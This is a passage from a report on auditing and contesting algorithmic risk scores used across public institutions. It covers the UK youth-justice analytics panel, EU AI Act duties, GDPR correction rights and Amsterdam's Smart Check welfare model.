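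Even a complete register would usually list each tool only under the body that runs it. The entry for the health service's crisis score might be accurate and still not mention that a probation service uses it. Entries would be more useful if they also listed every institution that receives the output and what each may do with it.

Without a central record, members of parliament have to ask each department separately. In November 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions whether it used any open-weight AI model, meaning one that anyone can download, from a developer based in China. The department said it did not, as UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records. The answer is clear, but it can't establish what other departments use or whether anyone in government keeps a full list.

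Other evidence suggests that the centre lacks an overview. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government's financial systems do not allow it to publish annual figures for digital transformation spending. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, added that abolishing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had highlighted concerns about who was responsible for digital change across government. Teams in that department had also worked on the transparency standard.

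A register tells an auditor that a system exists. An *impact assessment* should tell her what its users expected it to do to people. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to write one before they first use most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists. They must describe

- how they will use the system, for how long and how often,
- which groups of people it is likely to affect and what harm it could do them,
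- how people will oversee it, and
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when the facts change. This duty, like the others for these systems, does not apply yet.

An institution assesses itself under Article 27, so its assessment can inform an audit but not replace one. The assessment also has the weakness that The Hague court found in SyRI, where each body checked its own part. In the housing example, three institutions could each truthfully write that their own stage affects group B only moderately. The Act doesn't clearly require partners to write a joint assessment of the whole process, but it allows them to, and they would be wise to do so.

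### Britain's panel on predicting youth crime

The British government is planning a programme to explore whether machine learning on records from several services could help identify children who need support before they get drawn into crime. The programme would need an auditor who can examine the whole system, but it is still exploratory, so there is no national model to audit yet.

Ministers have a serious reason for trying. The Ministry of Justice's *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (2026), a White Paper published in May, says that agencies do not consistently share information and that children "fall through the cracks between services". It refers to the inquiry into the murder of three young children in Southport by a 17-year-old whom several agencies already knew. It also states that around 80 percent of prolific adult offenders first entered the justice system as children.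 Because that figure covers only people who became prolific offenders, it doesn't show how many children with a caution go on to offend as adults, which a model would have to predict.

#### Which records, and for what

Jake Richards, the youth justice minister, told parliament in March that he could not yet name the datasets the programme would use (Parallel Parliament, *Crime Prevention*, 2026). He said it might use information about a child's contact with youth justice, education, health, social care "or other relevant services". He expected public bodies to share this information under existing laws, with data protection assessments and sharing agreements. He also promised that the programme would not make automated decisions about individual children or replace professional judgement.

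The answer did not name police records. The White Paper says that many councils and youth justice services are already exploring how to use data better across education, social care, youth justice and policing. In August, the Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) described easier data sharing between youth justice workers, social workers, teachers and police as a natural starting point. It said this sharing could also make machine learning possible. Police data therefore seem likely to be included, although the ministry has not published a final list.

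The White Paper also offers a possible source of money, a new innovation fund with at least £1.5 million for 2027/28 and 2028/29. The government is inclined to make "preventative analytics and IT systems" one of the fund's first themes, so local trials could begin in 2027.

#### How the panel works

The government set up an advisory panel to guide this work. According to its terms of reference, *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice Advisory Panel* (2026), the panel provides "an additional layer of accountability and scrutiny". It considers whether models are valid, fair, explainable, lawful and in the child's long-term interests.

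Richards, the minister responsible for the programme, chairs the panel. The other core members are two officials from his ministry and the chief executive of the Youth Justice Board, a public body that the ministry sponsors. Unpaid independent advisers also attend. The first was Mark Mon-Williams, a professor of psychology at the University of Leeds, and the ministry looked for others with experience of youth offending, machine learning, law or ethics. The panel advises but makes no formal decisions. Members may not share unpublished information with the public or third parties, and the ministry can ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

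The panel also both makes proposals and reviews them, and someone who has proposed a model is not in a good position to scrutinise it a few months later.

#### The advice from June

The panel first met in late June, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not who said it. The ministry's summary suggests the members were quite critical.

They agreed that fragmented data is a problem and that prevention needs schools, social care and health services as well as youth justice. But they warned that talking about children in terms of "risk" within a justice system can help to criminalise them, especially if an unmet need or the effect of inequality is treated as a "risk factor". They preferred to speak of needs and strengths.

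One member pointed out that children change quickly, particularly between 11 and 15, so a pattern in earlier data may not continue. This is a strong objection to long-lasting scores. Members also wanted the ministry to look for hidden bias in the data, to involve caseworkers, children and families in the design, and to start with simple methods that it could explain to them. Some doubted whether services would have the staff to act on a concern that a model raised. Another member suggested working through practical examples, perhaps developed with local communities.

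The ministry said it would consider the advice and report back at the next meeting, in autumn 2026. It does not seem to have published an account of that meeting yet. The Solicitors Journal's *Ministers unite to tackle youth crime* reports a separate event, a round table on identifying children at risk earlier, which Richards held in Manchester on 17 September with leaders from policing, education and children's services.

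It is good that the ministry published a summary, but readers still can't tell which concerns most members shared, what the ministry had shown members, or which advice it will reject. The terms of reference don't require the ministry to explain why it rejects advice.

#### The case for a minister in the chair

The ministry has not published a specific defence of having the minister chair the panel, but it has argued more generally for moving oversight of youth justice into the ministry. In February it said that responsibility for "developing, funding and monitoring government policy should be under democratic oversight". It is therefore taking over several tasks from the Youth Justice Board, including setting standards and monitoring how local services perform.

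A confidential panel of advisers chaired by a minister has some advantages. Voters can remove a government but not an adviser, and parliament can question a minister about his decisions. A minister who chairs the panel also hears objections directly. New Zealand's minister might not have misread the study she stopped if she had spent an hour with the researchers. Confidentiality can help because officials may be more willing to show unfinished ideas to people who will not publish them. Since no system exists yet, the programme may need only a panel of advisers at this stage.

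But democratic oversight is a much stronger reason for the minister to make the decision than for him to lead the scrutiny of it. Parliament can hold him to account only if it knows what the panel told him, and the confidentiality rules let the ministry control what it learns. The changes to the Youth Justice Board add to the problem, because the ministry that promotes the technology will also monitor the services that use it.

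Another British panel has a different design. The Government Digital Service, which supports digital work across government, has a pilot panel on responsible AI chaired by Jeni Tennison, who comes from outside government and runs the campaign group Connected by Data. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes difficulties the panel has seen, such as how hard it is for public bodies to test language models without examples of good answers to compare with. Having an outside chair lets someone other than the minister tell the public what is going wrong, but this panel is also only advisory, so it is not an auditor.

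#### What an audit would have to cover

If local trials begin, the youth justice programme will need an auditor who can trace disparities across institutions, which neither panel can do. The White Paper acknowledges that outcomes differ between groups "at each stage" of the youth justice system, and that children in care and Black and Mixed Heritage boys face unacceptable disparities. The housing example raised the same problem, but with flats to allocate rather than burdens. A school might exclude one group slightly more often, social workers might record slightly more concerns about it, and a model might combine both differences into a higher score. The schools inspectorate could find the first difference tolerable, and an auditor of the model could find that it had processed the records correctly.

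An audit would therefore have to begin with the school and the social workers and follow children through to whatever the youth justice service does. It should include children who never appear in the model's output, since the purpose is to find those whom services overlook. The government could set aside part of the innovation fund for this and require recipients to cooperate with the auditor. It would have to decide this before the first trial, because the logs may not exist if the auditor starts two years later.

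### A single regulator or a joint audit

In September 2026, parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. A single regulator could solve some of the problems described here, because it could have the same powers over hospitals, councils, police forces and vendors, employ people who can examine how a model works internally, and give the public one place to send evidence.

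However, an AI regulator's remit would probably cover only AI. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and two of the three stages in the housing example might involve no software. The regulator might establish that the health service's score is accurate but have no power to ask why the provider turns away so many people from one group. It would also have to learn a great deal that other regulators already know about probation, housing and mental health.

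A joint audit may be more practical. One existing body, perhaps the national audit office, would lead it, with staff from the sector inspectorates and the equality body. Each would use its own legal powers to obtain evidence, but they would need permission to share it, which in many countries means changing the law. The lead body would also need a way to include councils and vendors outside its normal remit. Each inspectorate might write only its own chapter, so that nobody calculates the 61 percent figure. The lead body should therefore be responsible for tracing what happens to people from the first institution to the last.

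Partners can do some of this without a new law. Before any of them receives a score, they could all sign an agreement that names an outside auditor, gives her the objective and the logs, and requires each partner and vendor to report outcomes in the same form. Her report would go to every partner's regulator and to the public on the same day. If she found that the system had crossed a limit set in advance, and the partners had not fixed the problem within, say, 30 days, the health service would have to stop sending scores. A partner could still break the agreement or withdraw, so this is weaker than a legal duty, but a partner that withdrew would lose access to the score.

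## How affected people can find out, object and take part

An auditor who samples 500 files may never open the one that contains a mistake about a particular man. The man might spot the mistake at once, but only if he knows the file exists and is allowed to read it. Institutions can offer five things to people affected by a recommendation.

- *Notice* means telling people that a system exists, or that it has processed their data.
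- *Explanation* means telling a person how the system reached a result about them and what part it played in a decision.
- *Correction* means changing a false or incomplete record.
- *Appeal* means that someone with the power to change a decision looks at it again because the person objects.
- *Participation* means that affected people or their representatives help to shape a system, or to decide whether it should exist.

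An institution can provide public notice, explanation, correction, appeal or participation without providing the others. The Dutch algorithm register on Overheid.nl announced that Amsterdam's Smart Check model would use 15 data points to label welfare applications, but an applicant can't learn from a public entry why the model picked her application. A clinic might explain a false note in a patient's file but refuse to change it, or correct it only after he has lost a benefit and missed the deadline for an appeal. He might also win an appeal while the note stays in his file, where it could raise his next score. A panel of claimants might help choose a model's variables even though individual claimants never learn that the model flagged them.

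### One false note in four places

In a hypothetical case, a man on probation takes prescribed painkillers for his back. A receptionist at his clinic picks the wrong code, which adds drug dependence to his record. The regional health service copies the clinic's codes into the model that calculates its crisis score, and the error raises his score from 11 to 17. A benefits office calls everyone above 15 to a medical assessment and stops his payments when he misses it. His probation officer sees the same score and makes him report every week.

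The error is easiest to correct at the clinic. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the man can get a copy of his data, and under Article 16 he can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding his own statement. The clinic normally has a month to respond. It can easily fix a mistyped code, but a doctor who believed the diagnosis might keep it and attach the man's objection. A colleague reading the file would then see both views, but software that reads only the codes would still pick up the one for drug dependence. The bigger problem is that he has no reason to ask for his data, since nothing has gone wrong for him at the clinic.

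The health service holds a copy of the note and the score derived from it. Article 19 requires the clinic to tell every recipient of the note about the correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name those recipients if he asks. But it does not require anyone to recalculate the score. The health service has its own duty to keep personal data accurate, which is a good argument for recalculating, but the service could reply that a score of 17 was correct for the data it held at the time.

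The benefits office received only the score of 17, not the note, so the clinic has no duty to tell the office anything and may not know that the office is involved. The man can ask the office for his file and appeal against the loss of his payments. The file will show a score and a missed assessment, but nothing about drugs. He then has to work out that he needs to ask the health service next, and after that the clinic.

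The probation service may show him even less. If the EU directive on criminal justice data covers the service, it can restrict his access for reasons such as protecting an investigation, and the data protection authority may have to check the file for him. The service may also hold a new copy of the mistake. If his officer phoned a clinician about the score, as a careful officer would, the officer's own notes may now mention drugs, and no data feed will update them.

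Delays can make the error persist even when everybody does their job. Suppose the clinic corrects the code on 3 April and sends its records to the health service on 1 May. The health service recalculates scores on 1 July, and the benefits office checks for new scores every January. The office continues to act on the false score for nine months after the correction.

Partners could close most of these gaps by recording which entries went into each score and who received it. A correction at the clinic could then trigger a new score and a message to each office that had acted on the old one, but the offices would still have to reopen their decisions. The record of the missed assessment needs particular care because it is accurate, yet the office summoned him to the assessment only because of the note.

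### A single place to ask

Ceylan, a Dutch citizen quoted in Kersing's (2026) doctoral thesis, wants municipalities to show people all the information held about them, including "files, notifications, notes". The Dutch rules on data-sharing partnerships require less disclosure than this, but they do mean that people don't have to work out which office to contact.

Under the decree in Staatsblad, a request to a partnership's contact point counts as a request to all its joint controllers. In a Care and Safety House, where care, municipal and justice bodies discuss shared cases, the contact point is the mayor or the municipal executive of one participating municipality. The partnership must name the contact point on its website. The contact point is also responsible for telling people that the partnership is processing their data.

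Before granting a request or notifying anyone, the contact point consults the participants that handled the person's data. If one of them thinks a legal exception applies, the contact point must refuse to that extent. If six participants each saw grounds for an exception in one case out of ten, independently of each other, about 47 percent of requests would be refused at least in part. Real participants would often agree, so the figure would be lower, but the rule still favours the most secretive participant. A participant that claimed an exception must report when it lapses, but the article on requests does not mention contacting the person who asked again.

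Article 19 of the GDPR requires the source of a record to tell recipients about a correction. Under the decree, a participant that supplied a false record must also alert the organisation the record came from, so that it can check its own files, and must take all reasonable steps to destroy or correct the record without delay. If a House had received the note of drug dependence and found it to be wrong, the clinic would be told. Partnerships must also state, where possible, what information their advice is based on, unless the advice came from a case discussion, which is the main way the Houses work.

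### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk in an automated assessment. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not properly explained the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which is very unlikely to have been the reason for the refusal.

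The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) established that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in a form they can understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough, and a firm must explain the decision even if the process is complex. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in that case. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to such material.

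An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU's version is easier to understand but gives a person less information to check it with.

The ideal explanation for the man with the false note would be that he would have scored 11 without the entry for drug dependence. He would see the mistake immediately. But the health service could just as truthfully tell him that he would have scored 12 if he had moved house less often, and he would learn nothing about the note. It would be better to list every entry whose removal would bring him below the benefits office's threshold.

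The ruling applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, which since the SCHUFA case can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. Oddly, this means that the man's claim to an explanation of the score gets weaker the more seriously the probation officer thinks about his case herself.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of that gap, because it also covers decisions in which a human had a real say. It applies when an institution bases a decision on the output of one of the high-risk systems the Act lists, with a few exceptions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the institution for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The benefits office would have to explain how it used the 17,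 though it might be unable to explain where the 17 came from.

It isn't clear when the Article 86 right to an explanation takes effect. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. The requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed to December 2027, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. An institution could therefore argue that it doesn't have to give explanations before December 2027, and a court may have to decide. For older systems intended for public authorities, the Act's deadline is August 2030.

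### Flags that nobody can appeal

In *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) explain that people can normally go to an administrative court only to challenge a *decision*. The law defines this as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law, which roughly means that it changes somebody's rights or duties. Stopping someone's payments does that, but a flag that prompts an investigator to look more closely probably doesn't. Neither an authority's choice to use an algorithm nor the use itself is a decision in this sense, so anyone who objects to either has to go to the civil courts.

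Being flagged for investigation can harm people even if they are later cleared. Amsterdam's investigators can ask welfare applicants for bank records, summon them to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments are delayed in the meantime. More than half of the investigations into applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An applicant who is investigated and then gets her benefit has nothing to appeal against, except perhaps the delay. So the people a model has most clearly wronged are among the least likely to bring its errors before an administrative judge.

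People whose flag does lead to an unfavourable decision are better placed. Dutch courts require authorities to disclose, on their own initiative, the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision. The person and the court also receive relevant electronic data as part of the case documents, unless there are compelling reasons for secrecy. The man could use his appeal against the benefits office to obtain its data, but the office holds only a score, and it is uncertain whether these rules would also give him access to the health service's files.

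Allowing an appeal against every flag would be expensive and would warn the few applicants who are committing fraud. It would be cheaper to tell people, once an investigation is over, that a model had flagged them, which entries it had used, and how to have a false one removed. They could then have the mistake corrected before their next application.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Smart Check shows what happens when a city tests a model for fairness and consults affected people before relying on it. It belonged to one city's welfare department, so it is not direct evidence about systems that span institutions. The model was meant to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine, a first screening otherwise done by caseworkers. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and used information such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not gender,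 nationality or age. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save 2.4 million euros a year.

Fairness depended on what one counted. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
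| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is defensible, but it is a value judgment. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, evening out one measure tends to make another less even.

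Developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western nationalities. They did the opposite among cases that had not merited investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly closed, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew.

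In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new model, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations mostly increased, but they were barely more or less likely to find something. One likely reason for the increase is that more than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of people. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias.

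The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports published the underlying totals, so its version is easier to check, but the city had computed those totals and could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they didn't, nobody can say with confidence how the model compared with them.

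### What participation changed

The Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, had objected long before the pilot. City staff presented the model to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, because the model would affect citizens' fundamental rights while adding little value. The council said that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

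The city took age and some other variables out of the model and carried on. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended it because he could not be sure of preventing discrimination, and the city council agreed in April 2024.

The recipients' advice clearly changed the model's variables, but it is much less clear that it influenced the decision to stop using the model. That decision came 20 months later, after the pilot had gone badly and Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also recommended ending it. The city had treated the recipients' objection to the whole project as a request to remove certain variables. Testing for bias could not have resolved the complaint about proportionality, which politicians should have settled before the city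 spent what it estimates at about 535,000 euros.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, doubts that the council would ever have supported the model and says there was too much emotion in the group. Rejecting a project is a legitimate result of participation, though he may be right that people who distrust a project from the start can't help much with its design. A city that will discuss only the variables should tell participants so at the first meeting.

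Stopping the model didn't make welfare checks fair. The city has returned to relying on caseworkers, and its tests had shown that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. It promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, who served on the Participation Council, told the reporters that recipients had always called the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates would have preferred the city to work on the cost of living, the paperwork, and officials' distrust of claimants.

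In January 2024, three months before the final vote on Smart Check, the city abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. Until a replacement was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent claimants, but no local law would require it to. The evaluation may well have been fair, but advisers are in a weak position when the city they criticise can dissolve their council.

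### Who can use these rights

Access, correction and appeal happen only if somebody asks for them. CK won in court in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get an explanation about a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. A man who has just lost his income is unlikely to keep trying for that long. At a Dutch hearing transcribed by the service 1848, a speaker described people applying for social assistance who had no computer and could not afford to print the documents they had to send. Many of them gave up. If people abandon an application for money they need, few will write to three institutions about a score they have never seen.

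Relying on individual complaints can also concentrate the remaining errors among the people least able to complain. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same false note, and 500 of them find official forms easy while 500 don't. If 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second get the note corrected, 200 errors remain in the first group and 450 in the second. The people who struggle with forms started with half of the errors and now have 69 percent of those that remain. The clinic has handled 350 corrections and may think its procedure works well.

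Others can act for affected people. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes how civil rights activists took SyRI to court on behalf of people who might never learn that it had checked them. Dutch civil courts hear class actions against automated systems. Interest groups may also have standing in the administrative courts if their statutes and actual work serve the interests at stake. Representatives can also take up problems that don't belong to any one person's case. For example, The Hague's council of benefit clients began working on the computer problem after hearing about it.

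That reply is convincing for rules and designs but much less so for individual people's files. The SyRI judgment struck down a law without correcting anyone's record. Groups also have to choose their cases, and the people they speak for may want different things. When Amsterdam reweighted its model to treat nationalities more equally, the model became less fair to parents. A council representing about 35,000 welfare recipients would have had to speak for both the parents and the people the change was meant to help.

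Institutions could instead use one complaint to find the same mistake in other people's records. Once a clinic learns that a receptionist picked the wrong code, it can search for other patients on painkillers with the same code and ask a doctor to check them. In the example, a single complaint might be enough to find all 1,000 false notes, including those of patients who would never have asked. For mistakes that no search can find, the partnership could pay an independent adviser whom people can authorise to request their files, check that a correction reaches every office and appeal before the deadline.
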